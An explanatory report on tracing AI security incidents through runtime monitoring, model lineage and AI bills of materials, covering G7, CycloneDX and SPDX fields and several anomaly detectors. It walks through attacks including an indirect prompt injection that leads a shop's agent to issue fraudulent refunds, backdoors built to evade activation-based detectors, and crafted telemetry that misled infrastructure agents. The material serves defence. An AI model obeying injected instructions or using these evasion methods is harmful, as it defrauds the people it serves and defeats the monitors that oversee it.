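# Runtime monitoring, model lineage and AI bills of materials in AI security incidents

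## What an AI security incident is and which records help to trace it

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, tampers with one of its components, or uses the system to attack others. Tracing an incident means noticing it, finding the component at fault, and finding every other system that shares that component. Three kinds of record help. Runtime monitoring records and checks what a model does while it is running. Model lineage is the record of which earlier models a model's makers started from and what they did to them. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable list of a system's components, including models and datasets as well as ordinary software.

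Many AI failures are not security incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026, proposed separating attacks on AI from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Attacks on AI include prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning. Misuse and malfunction include a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions and a state actor that runs a hacking campaign through several accounts with an AI provider. The definition above includes the hacking campaign, because it is an attack and an investigator would look for it in the provider's logs, but excludes the chatbot.

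Early in an investigation, it can be hard to tell a security incident from an ordinary fault. A model's answers may get worse because its inputs differ from those it learned from, which engineers call drift, or because someone has poisoned its data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry group's guide, lists drift detection among the telemetry (records emitted by a running system) that defenders should collect, and links it to both explanations.

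### The parts of an AI system

An assistant that answers customers' questions for a shop is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted. Code libraries load the weights and do the arithmetic. The training datasets shaped the weights but are usually absent from the running system. The shop's developers write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every customer's message. They also keep a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents such as the returns policy. The software finds the passages closest to the customer's question and adds them to the model's input. The assistant may also have tools, which are functions that the model can call to look up an order or issue a refund. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in several steps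 is an agent.

The shop's developers may download a model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and run it on their own machines. Or they may send each request over the internet to a provider that keeps the weights private. In that case the shop cannot inspect the weights and depends on the provider for any account of what changed and when.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count nearly all of this, along with monitoring components and human operators, as part of the system that needs securing. They have good reason to define it so broadly, because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

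Models are also often built from other models. Most developers fine-tune a base model rather than train a large model from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on their own examples, which changes its weights slightly. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs without copying any weights. A fault in a popular base model can therefore end up in many products that can't be linked to it by name.

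### How attackers compromise it

| Compromise | What the attacker does | Component it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Hides a program in the file that runs when someone loads the model | The model file |
| Poisoned training data | Alters the examples a model learns from, sometimes to plant a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | The dataset, and through it the weights |
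| Poisoned software package | Puts malicious code into a library that AI systems install | The library |
| Prompt injection | Gets the model to treat the attacker's text as instructions | Often none, though the text may sit in the retrieval store |
| Model theft through the interface | Sends many queries and trains a copy on the answers | None |
| Stolen credentials | Logs in with someone else's key or password | None, unless the attacker goes on to change something |

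The last column matters most for tracing because an attack that alters no component leaves an inventory of parts unchanged. An investigator then has to rely on logs of what the system did.

Developers save a model by serialising it, which packs it into a file that other machines can load. An attacker can add code to this file that runs when a machine loads it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with agencies from seven other countries in March 2026, recommends formats that hold only weights and no executable code. It also cites 2025 research that found malicious model files still reaching popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. Attackers can also break malware into pieces and hide them in the weights, which antivirus software may not scan.

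Backdoors are harder to find than malicious code because a backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears. An attacker who can modify the weights directly can plant one without touching the training data. Poisoned packages are more familiar from conventional software security. NCSC-NZ mentions a 2024 case in which users who installed a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it.

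In prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system instructions by typing them directly or by planting them in a web page, email or document that the system will later read. The second method is called indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection has no close equivalent in a model file or a library. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injection may have other aims, such as sending private data to the attacker. They also warn against treating attack types as mutually exclusive. One poisoned document in a retrieval store can deliver an injection that first exposes the system prompt and then calls a tool with more privileges than it needed. An investigator who traced the damage only as far as the tool call would miss the poisoned document.

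### Three questions and the records that bear on them

An investigator has to establish whether something went wrong, which component caused it, and what else contains that component. The Coalition for Secure AI gives nearly the same order for triage: confirm that there is a security incident, determine which components are affected, and estimate how far the compromise extends. The last step mainly covers affected users and data. If a base model has been tampered with, the investigator has to search more widely, including systems that use the model but where nobody has noticed a problem yet.

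Runtime monitoring mainly helps investigators tell whether something went wrong. It can also help them find the cause if each log entry includes the model version, the retrieved documents and the tool calls behind an answer. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping the raw outputs too. A model generally does not give the same output twice for the same input, so investigators cannot count on reproducing a bad answer.

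Large-scale monitoring relies on automatic detectors, which make mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. Even a rate that sounds low can produce more false alerts than a security team can handle. If a service receives 100,000 requests a day, ten of them attacks, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 1,000 harmless requests a day. Even if it catches all ten attacks, only about one alert in a hundred will correspond to an attack.

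An AIBOM helps identify which component is at fault and which other systems contain it. Once researchers report that a particular library or model is compromised, a company can search its AIBOMs for that item instead of asking every team what it uses. Companies can search a software bill of materials (SBOM), the older list on which the AIBOM builds, in the same way. According to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, a recipient should also be able to conclude from a component's absence that a newly reported flaw does not affect them. That conclusion is reliable only if the list is complete. CISA states that SBOMs significantly improve response times, and the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, makes a similar claim for AI systems in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for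 artificial intelligence* (2026). The reasoning is sensible, but neither agency gives a measurement.

A file's hash is a more dependable basis for such a search than its name, which anyone can change. A hash is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from the file's contents, and changing any bit of the file changes the value. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, so an investigator who has the hash of a tampered model can find every exact copy of it under any name.

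A digital signature also lets users check who signed the file. The publisher signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed it and that it hasn't changed since. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the file was safe to begin with. NCSC-NZ points out that these methods compare a file with its source, so they miss any tampering before publication. For example, if a publisher unknowingly signs a backdoored model, the signature is still valid.

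A search by hash finds only exact copies of a tampered model. Fine-tuning or merging changes the weights, and therefore the hash, but the new model may still carry the backdoor. An investigator who knows the tampered model's lineage, or can infer it from the weights, can also identify descendants that may be affected. Some of these may be clean, since NCSC-NZ recommends fine-tuning as one technique that can disrupt malicious changes to a model.

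### Where the grouping comes from

These records developed separately. Engineers monitored machine-learning systems for drift and falling accuracy well before security teams began to search the same logs for prompt injection. Monitoring practice is still unsettled. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on it in 2025 and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the gaps, barriers and open questions that emerged.

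The AI bill of materials is adapted from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which in turn came from manufacturing. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the idea back to itemised engineering drawings for weapons in the First World War. A community project released the SPDX format in 2011 to describe software packages and their licences. The CycloneDX format followed in 2018, to help find vulnerabilities that reach a product through its dependencies. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) formalised the idea of an SBOM the same year. In May 2021 a presidential order required SBOMs for software sold to federal agencies, and that July the NTIA published a list of minimum elements. The standard example of why SBOMs are needed is Log4Shell, a flaw that came to light in December 2021 in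 a widely used logging library, which was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects.

AI developers had meanwhile been documenting their work in other forms, notably "model cards", which describe a model's characteristics and intended uses. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023, and SPDX did so in 2024. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed and linked AI inventories, criticizes both formats because listing a model does not by itself connect it to the other items on the list. A security team that learns of a flaw in a training library needs to know which models were built with it, but *TAIBOM* finds that both formats attach the flaw to a package without relating it to the training process. This comparison comes from people promoting a rival design, but the missing link is a real problem for anyone tracing an incident.

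In April 2025, the security firm HiddenLayer (2025) released version 2.0 of its AISec Platform, which combines lineage, inventory and monitoring in one commercial package. Its Model Genealogy feature tracks how developers trained, fine-tuned and modified a model. The platform also generates an AIBOM for every model it scans, and its updated dashboards display runtime activity such as attempted prompt injections. The announcement describes what the company was selling but isn't evidence that the product works, because it contains no detection rate, no false-positive rate and no incident that a customer traced with it. HiddenLayer also gives no data to support its promise to cut the time from experiment to production "from months to weeks".

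Governments have since moved towards a common inventory but have not yet agreed on a baseline. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for what it calls an "SBOM for AI". These include lineage in the description of each model, so one document can in principle hold both kinds of record. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a voluntary list of 48 fields, some of them open-ended, can hardly serve as a baseline, and they find no broad agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. CISA's July 2026 update applies the ordinary SBOM elements to AI software and adds none specific to AI.

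## What an AI bill of materials contains and how it narrows a search

The most detailed official list of what an AIBOM should contain is the G7 cybersecurity agencies' *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, from May 2026. It builds on a June 2025 concept paper by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed the main headings. Experts from the agencies then worked out the fields under each heading, adding and removing some headings.

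The G7 list is voluntary, but parallel obligations in the EU AI Act will bind companies once they take effect, according to a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group intends the list to supplement the ordinary SBOM fields, which developers should still fill in for the code around the model.

The elements fall into seven clusters. Friedman and Leiserson count 48 elements, but the clusters list 50.

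### The seven clusters

The metadata cluster describes the AIBOM itself. An investigator would look first at the timestamp, because a list last updated in March can't include a component that arrived in April. The generation context records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program that can run. A list made from source code may differ from one that a scanner made from the finished product. Other fields give the author, the scanning tool and the tool's version. If a scanner is found to overlook some kind of model file, an investigator can use these fields to find the lists it produced.

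System-level properties record the AI system's producer and version, the models, databases and tools in it, and how data moves between them. The data-flow field is the most useful for tracing an attack. It can include where input enters and output leaves, the outside services that the system calls, and any connection to the web. An investigator can use these details to work out how a poisoned document might have reached the shop's assistant, and which systems send requests to a provider whose model is under suspicion. A separate field on data usage can link to documentation of what the system logs.

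It isn't always obvious where a system ends. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs before he and Leiserson wrote their memo, gave an example on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). A government customer once wanted a list "down to the load balancer", the equipment that spreads incoming requests across servers. Friedman thought the application's owner probably wouldn't know which load balancer the hosting company used, and he wondered what the customer would do with the information.

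The models cluster is the most important for tracing a tampered model. It includes a name, a version, a producer, at least one identifier that software can look up, and a hash. It must also include the hash algorithm, because different algorithms give different values for the same file.

Two firms could follow the G7's guidance and use the same model but record different hashes, so a search by hash could miss one of them. The G7's definition of the hash field closely matches CISA's definition for ordinary software, which calls for the hash of an "executable component artifact", but a model's weights are not a program. The G7's example allows a hash of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts". Developers also often split a large model's weights across several files, each with its own hash.

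Lineage has no field of its own, so it goes in the model description, along with the model's capabilities, intended uses, known weaknesses and software dependencies. The G7 group suggests recording the predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation, and any known derivatives. A person can easily read such a description, but a program searching thousands of them for one parent may miss it, because one author will write out the parent's full name and another will write "our tuned 7B model". On the podcast, Friedman called loosely structured AIBOM data "metadata poetry", a phrase he had just heard. Language models might be able to read it, but he thought it risky to base security decisions on software that may interpret the same passage differently each time.

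Friedman and Leiserson propose a separate field for lineage. They would also distinguish the organisation that supplied a model from the one that created it, which helps if someone has uploaded a tampered copy of a reputable company's model. They concede that lineage becomes hard to document after a model is extensively retrained or merged with another.

The ordinary SBOM fields don't reliably fill this gap. CISA's July 2026 update defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. A fine-tuned model saved with its own full set of weights runs without the parent's file, so the parent isn't a dependency under that definition. The G7's metadata cluster has a broader dependency field that also covers software "largely derived" from other software. An author could reasonably use that field for models.

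The datasets cluster covers data from every stage of a model's life. Its provenance field records where the data came from, who created it, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. If researchers found poisoned pages in a public web collection, an investigator would search this field for the collection and the hash field for the exact copy. Another field can record that one dataset derives largely from another, so the investigator can follow the contamination further.

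Much of this information may be missing. Friedman and Leiserson note that very large or scattered collections are difficult to hash, and that many of the biggest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. A missing entry is still useful if the author explains why it is missing, and CISA now asks authors to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. An investigator can ask the supplier for withheld information, but may have to test the model itself to find out what the author doesn't know.

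The infrastructure cluster lists the firmware, libraries and frameworks needed to run the system, and links to a hardware bill of materials if there is one. An investigator would check it after news of a poisoned package, but a thorough search also has to include the system-level properties and the model description, which cover software dependencies too. Daniel Bardenstein, head of the security company Manifest Cyber, said 90% of AI security is traditional software security, in remarks published by ReversingLabs, another security company. Bardenstein gave no basis for the figure, but an ordinary list of software packages is a sensible place to start.

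Security properties include defences such as access controls and filters on inputs and outputs. An investigator can check which of them should have stopped an attack. This cluster also links to the producer's security contact file and to a database of known vulnerabilities. The database link can stay useful after the AIBOM is finished, because maintainers can add flaws discovered later.

The last cluster, key performance indicators, contains security test results and operating figures such as uptime and response time. These give an investigator a baseline for comparison but don't identify a faulty component.

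The group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy but decided against it. It accepted that this information could help people assess how much damage a compromise might do, but noted that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. As a result, an agent that drafts refunds for a person to approve and an agent that issues them on its own could have very similar AIBOMs. The group also warns that an AIBOM "by itself is not sufficient". Organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

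### How CycloneDX and SPDX record a model

The G7 agencies did not prescribe a file format. CISA identifies two in wide use, CycloneDX and SPDX.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component, like a code library. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, issued in March 2026, gives the example of Qwen-7B, a language model on Hugging Face. The record lists the type as `machine-learning-model`, the manufacturer as Alibaba Cloud and the supplier as Hugging Face. Its main identifier is a package URL, a standard string containing the hub, the model's name there and a version. Developers don't always number model versions as they do software releases, so the version here is a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of the whole repository.

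A commit hash differs from the hash of the weights file, so if an advisory contains only the file's hash, a search through records like this one will find nothing. Someone would have to download the repository as it stood at the recorded commit and hash the files, which may be impossible if the hub has removed the repository. CycloneDX has a separate field for file hashes, and records meant to be useful in an incident should include both the commit hash and the file hash.

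The guide also explains how to record quantised models. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on smaller machines. The guide's example is a repository with four quantised versions of Qwen3-8B, each in its own file. The files have different hashes, so searching for one file's hash won't find the others.

CycloneDX records a component's descent in a field called pedigree. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*, the formal standard for the format, defines pedigree as data on a component's lineage or the process behind it. CycloneDX has fully supported pedigree since 2019, four years before it covered AI, because programmers also copy and modify one another's code.

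SPDX organises the same facts as elements joined by relationships, each of which has a type and runs from one element to another. It groups fields by subject into profiles. The AI profile includes fields for the type of model, its limitations and its energy use. The Dataset profile requires each dataset to have exactly one relationship to the licence that the record's author has concluded applies to it. Authors also use relationships to record a model's training data and ancestry.

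Suppose the shop fine-tunes Qwen-7B on its old customer conversations. The table shows how its developers could record the main facts in each format. SHA-256 is a common hash algorithm.

| Fact | Sample value | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of item | Language model | Component of type `machine-learning-model` | `AIPackage` element |
| Exact file | SHA-256 hash of the new weights file | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
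| Training data | Shop conversations, version 3 | `data` component, listed in the model card | `trainedOn` relationship to a `DatasetPackage` |
| Derived from | Qwen-7B, commit ef3c5c9 | `pedigree`, under `ancestors` | `descendantOf` relationship to Qwen-7B |

In this example, the link to the parent is in the child's record. An investigator who starts with a tampered parent therefore has to search all the other records for mentions of it, then repeat the search for each child found, because a grandchild's record may list only its immediate parent.

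The newest version in CycloneDX's release history is 1.7, from October 2025. The project announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. SPDX's AI and dataset profiles are part of version 3.0.1. In January 2026, SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1, for testing only (SPDX, 2026). The candidate has 76 relationship types, up from 59, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026).

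More types allow greater precision but also give authors more ways to record the same fact. Friedman worried on the podcast that new features would be of little use if two organisations implemented them differently. Toolmakers also struggle to keep up. The host, Josh Bressers, who works for Anchore, a company that sells SBOM software, said that the developers of Syft, an open-source scanner, had to write much of the code library for SPDX 3 themselves because none existed in their programming language.

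### Searching 40 systems for one file

A hypothetical firm runs 40 AI systems and has an AIBOM for each. Researchers publish an advisory about a backdoor in a copy of a popular base model and include the hash of the tampered file. Eleven of the firm's systems run that file or a model made from it, but nobody at the firm knows this yet.

| Step | Systems found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Search the AIBOMs for the hash | 3 | 3 |
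| Search for models that declare the tampered model as a parent | 5 | 8 |
| Compare the weights of models with no declared parent | 2 | 10 |
| Ask the outside provider | 1 | 11 |

The hash search is quick and gives almost no false alarms, but it can miss affected systems. If the firm treated the absence of the hash as proof that a system was unaffected, it would clear all 37 of the other systems and be wrong about eight of them.

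Five of the eight run fine-tuned copies whose AIBOMs declare the parent model. This step depends on how precisely each AIBOM identifies that parent. If a record gives only the base model's name, it will match whether the team started from the tampered copy or a clean one. The firm would then have to find out where and when the team downloaded the file.

Two more systems run copies with no declared parent, perhaps because a contractor left the field blank, so a text search for the parent will miss them. The firm holds their weights and can compare these with the tampered model's weights to test for common ancestry. The AIBOMs can help it decide which of the 32 remaining systems to check first. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's architecture and number of weights unchanged, and the G7 list has a field for both, so the firm can leave models that differ until last.

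The eleventh system sends its requests to an outside provider, so the firm has no weights to examine. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, warns that the AIBOM for a closed model may contain only generic details such as the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash. With those details, the firm can still identify which systems depend on the provider and which version to ask about.

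This example assumes that every AIBOM entry is accurate and that the weight comparison is free of errors. Even under these favorable assumptions, the firm would have to test the fine-tuned copies to learn whether the backdoor survived.

### Systems that change after release

A common objection to AIBOMs is that they are static. Suppose the shop makes an AIBOM when it launches its assistant in January. In March a developer rewrites the system prompt and lets the assistant issue refunds without approval. The model and code libraries stay the same. In April an attacker uses prompt injection to obtain refunds, and the January AIBOM contains neither the new prompt nor the new permission.

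Friedman and Leiserson accept much of this objection. They write that an AIBOM cannot fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a particular moment. Agents make the problem worse, since a system may create an agent for one task, authorise it to use certain tools and shut it down when the task is finished. This could all happen between two versions of the inventory.

One response is to make new records more often. CISA calls for a new SBOM with every software version or update. Ngo recommends generating AIBOMs after data preparation, at training, at deployment, and whenever the model, its datasets or its dependencies change. CISA concedes that making a new SBOM for every change to a constantly changing online service may overwhelm both the producer and the operator, and suggests that software could capture snapshots automatically. The shop would also have to treat a new prompt or permission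 as an update. Existing formats partly support this. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy*, for example, reserves property names for prompts.

Version 2.0 of CycloneDX should go further. According to its announcement, it will let authors record what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve its actions. A separate part will record what people have observed the system doing, and a mismatch between the two records would be a useful warning. However, the project expects agents to write some of these records, and a compromised agent could leave out evidence against it. The project also envisages checks by a test suite or an independent assessor, which investigators would need before relying on such a record.

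The shop can also link its AIBOMs to its logs. The CycloneDX guide's sample file has a serial number and a version number. If the assistant's software copied both into every log entry, an investigator looking at a suspicious refund in April could retrieve the AIBOM that was current at the time, with its prompt and permissions. The shop would have to keep its old AIBOMs. The attacker's message and the refund call would still appear only in the log.

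### What specialists asked for in 2026

On the podcast, Friedman advised starting with a few basic facts about an AI system besides its software: which model it uses, how that model was fine-tuned, what data went into it and how the data has changed. He expects organisations to eventually combine their software, hardware, cryptography and AI inventories into what he calls an "OmniBOM". For now, he would develop each inventory separately, because people are still struggling with SBOMs, the simplest of them.

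The memo with Leiserson takes the same approach. Under its model legislation, officials would consider 21 fields and have 540 days to settle on a minimum list. Leiserson told ReversingLabs that policymakers shouldn't demand AIBOMs immediately, "because we don't know what that means". Until the list is settled, the memo would have customers require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions about it. That would help the firm in the example with its eleventh system, because the provider would have to know whether it used the tampered model. But, as the memo acknowledges, the customer has to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough.

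Krti Tallam, a security architect at Kamiwaza AI, set a more demanding standard in the same article. Tallam wants organisations to be able to verify the chain of custody of everything that has shaped a system's behaviour. ReversingLabs concluded that most organisations can't do this yet.

Friedman also complained that organisations make little use of the inventories they already have. He blamed security vendors in particular, and said that only one asset-management tool could read SBOM data. In September, in RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), he said that companies that once sold only SBOM tools had all changed course after realising that customers needed to use the lists, not just have them. Spice Labs, which Friedman advises, sponsored that conversation. He returned to the subject in November, in a podcast episode that Schleifer introduces in *Software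 Transparency Is Changing* (2026).

Friedman would eventually like customers to be able to ask whether a product contains anything from a given company or list of dangerous components, without reading the inventory themselves. CycloneDX's developers are working on an interface for such questions, the Transparency Exchange API.

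## How runtime monitoring records and flags the behaviour of a deployed model

An AIBOM can list the model and tools that the shop's assistant had in April, but what the assistant did with them can only be found in a log. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and splits runtime monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. At the define stage, the shop's staff decide what counts as normal, for example that no customer gets more than two refunds a week.

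### From event to response

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel. The assistant's software retrieves a document that an attacker has altered, and the model follows the attacker's instructions and calls the refund tool. The shop could record this event in four places:

- At the gateway, a program that passes every request to the model and every answer back. A gateway can serve many applications and can refuse a request, but it may not know which part of the input came from a retrieved document.
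- In the application, where developers add recording code to the assistant's own software. This code has access to the customer's account, the retrieved document and the tool call. It misses anything that happens outside that software.
- Inside the model, where the server can record activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model computes for a given input. Only whoever runs the weights can do this.
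- In the operating system, which receives a system call whenever a program opens a file, starts another program or makes a network connection.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published methods for logging agents work from inside the application, and only a few combine this with observation from outside. One outside tool, AgentSight, places probes in the core of the operating system and at the interface where software encrypts its traffic. It can monitor an agent's messages to the model and their effects on the machine without any change to the agent. Matching messages to their effects is hard, because a system call may show that a process opened a customer file but not which message led to it.

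The records then go into storage, preferably on a different machine, because an attacker who takes over the assistant could otherwise rewrite them. The design in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) sends events to an isolated logging environment for this reason. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents, uses append-only files, to which the software in normal operation adds records but never changes or deletes them, so an investigator can replay them in order.

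Isolation doesn't stop an attacker from adding text to the log, since the system logs whatever the attacker sends. This is dangerous if a language model reads the log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading telemetry, which led agents managing computer infrastructure to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked these attacks.

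A detector scores each event or group of events and raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold. A person then reads the related records and decides what to do. The shop might block the refund, withdraw the tool, or roll back to an earlier model or system prompt. *BekchiAI* (2026), a monitoring platform, also includes a remote switch for stopping an agent. An automatic check can prevent the refund only if it finishes before the tool runs.

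Naveed and colleagues found that software now handles most detection and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. The automatic responses in their sources were mainly blocking unacceptable content and retraining the model. Retraining is a suitable response to drift, but after a poisoning attack it could feed the attacker's data back into the model.

### What a useful log entry holds

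| Field | Example from the shop | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | Customer, conversation and request numbers | Which other events belong to the same conversation |
| Prompt and output | System prompt, customer's message, answer | What text the model received and produced |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Whether the model changed before the incident |
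| Retrieved document identifiers | Returns policy, document 123 | Which document carried an injection |
| Tool arguments and result | Refund of £80 on order 5521, completed | What the assistant did |
| Policy decision | Allowed under refund policy 7 | Why no rule stopped it |
| User approval | None requested | Whether a person authorised it |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard field names from an open-source telemetry project, cover the first five rows and are still in development. They have separate fields for the model the application requested, such as `gpt-4`, and the model that generated the response, such as `gpt-4-0613`. An investigator needs the second name because a provider can change which version the first name refers to.

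For retrieval, OpenTelemetry suggests recording each document's identifier and relevance score. If someone edits the document later, the identifier will lead to the new text, so the shop should also log a hash of each document and keep old versions.

The OpenTelemetry fields for a tool call do not include policy decisions or approvals, so developers have to add them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the credential it used, and records which version of the policy allowed the call. With entries like this, an investigator could find which calls used a particular credential after the agent's plan changed.

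Wang and colleagues found that agent logs usually include inputs and outputs, but less often permissions or the agent's reasoning. Some tools reconstruct missing reasoning from the surrounding records. Investigators should treat these reconstructions as guesses about why the agent acted, not as evidence of how it reasoned.

### How detectors flag an anomaly

The simplest detector is a fixed rule. The shop might hold every refund above £100 for approval and limit each account to 30 requests a minute. Rules are fast, and a reviewer can see exactly why one produced an alert. A rate limit also slows model theft through the interface. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend query throttling against it but consider word-matching filters fragile. An attacker can evade these filters by switching languages or substituting similar-looking characters without changing the meaning.

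Classifiers are better at recognising reworded attacks. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmless and suspicious. Some teams instead prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. Both can read the customer's message, the retrieved documents and the answer, but they don't help much when the text looks ordinary. For example, a thief who has logged in with a customer's password may ask for a refund in the same words the customer would use.

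#### Comparing today's outputs with a baseline

Some changes are invisible in any single conversation but show up in totals. The shop could sort the assistant's responses into categories and compare today's shares with those from a normal period. One common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, apply to language models:

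$$D_{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the baseline, $q_i$ is its share today, and $m_i$ is the average of the two. Each sum measures how far one set of shares is from the average set, and the divergence is the mean of the two sums. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no category in common.

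Suppose 90% of responses are normally answers, 8% are transfers to staff and 2% are refunds. If answers fall to 80% and refunds rise to 12%, the divergence is about 0.03. The shop would have to compare this with day-to-day variation before raising an alert. A sale or a postal strike could also increase refunds.

Twenty fraudulent refunds among a million responses would give a divergence of about 0.000000004, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The method is useful for detecting large changes, such as a provider replacing a model or a poisoned document reaching most customers.

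Garcia-Lorite and Merino used a more controlled version, sending the same prompt many times and comparing the distributions of answers. The shop could repeat a fixed set of prompts every night, so that changes in its customers' behaviour wouldn't affect the result. This method needs no access to the weights, but every repetition costs money, and rare responses may never appear in the sample. It would also miss a backdoor unless one of the prompts contained its trigger.

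#### Measuring the model's activations

A backdoor, a jailbreak or an injected instruction may produce unusual activations even when the text looks normal. To measure how unusual they are, engineers often use the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activation measurements for a new request and $\mu$ is the list of their averages over normal requests, so $x-\mu$ is how far each measurement is from its average. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a table of how much each measurement normally varies and which ones vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, gives more weight to deviations in measurements that normally vary little. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

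If the measurements vary independently, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, each expressed in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A request that is 3 standard deviations from average on one measurement and 4 on another has a distance of 5.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies this idea to the change in activations from one layer to the next. Its detector, calibrated on 200 harmless examples, scores each request before the model produces its first word. *TrajGuard* (2026) keeps measuring the distance while the model writes, so it may catch a jailbreak that develops partway through an answer.

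These methods don't require anyone to know the trigger in advance, but they need access to the activations, so the shop can't use them on a model it reaches only through a provider's interface. They also assume that a compromised request looks different inside the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that distance-based detectors did little better than chance on some language-model backdoors. It also cites work in which researchers trained a backdoor so that its activations would resemble normal ones.

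#### Watching tool calls and system calls

The order of an agent's actions can reveal more than its words. An assistant that reads a returns policy and then exports the customer list has probably received instructions from somewhere other than the customer. BekchiAI compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it called, and lists any that were unplanned or missing. This works less well if the injection arrives before the agent plans, because the plan may include the attacker's action. The fraudulent refund is also hard to spot this way, since issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job.

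Attacks of this kind have received little study. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% of them dealt with prompts and other inputs, and only 4.7% with actions such as tool misuse.

System calls provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's text. A process that serves a language model normally reads the model's weights, uses the processor and answers requests. If it starts a command shell or connects to an unknown server, the cause may be malicious code in a model file or a poisoned package. A rule that flags these actions would produce more false alarms for an agent that writes and runs code, because such an agent makes many unusual system calls legitimately.

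The following table matches these signals to the compromises from the first section.

| Compromise | Most useful signal | How it may escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | System calls when the file loads | It runs before recording starts |
| Backdoor | Activations, or harmful output after the trigger | Nobody monitoring has access to the activations, and the output looks normal |
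| Poisoned package | New processes and connections | It sends data over a connection already in use |
| Prompt injection | Classifiers and tool calls | The injected action resembles routine work |
| Model theft through the interface | Number and pattern of queries | The thief spreads them over many accounts |
| Stolen credentials | Unusual locations, times or tool use | The thief behaves like the account's owner |

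### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 20 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it will flag 18 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so less than 2% of its alerts are attacks.

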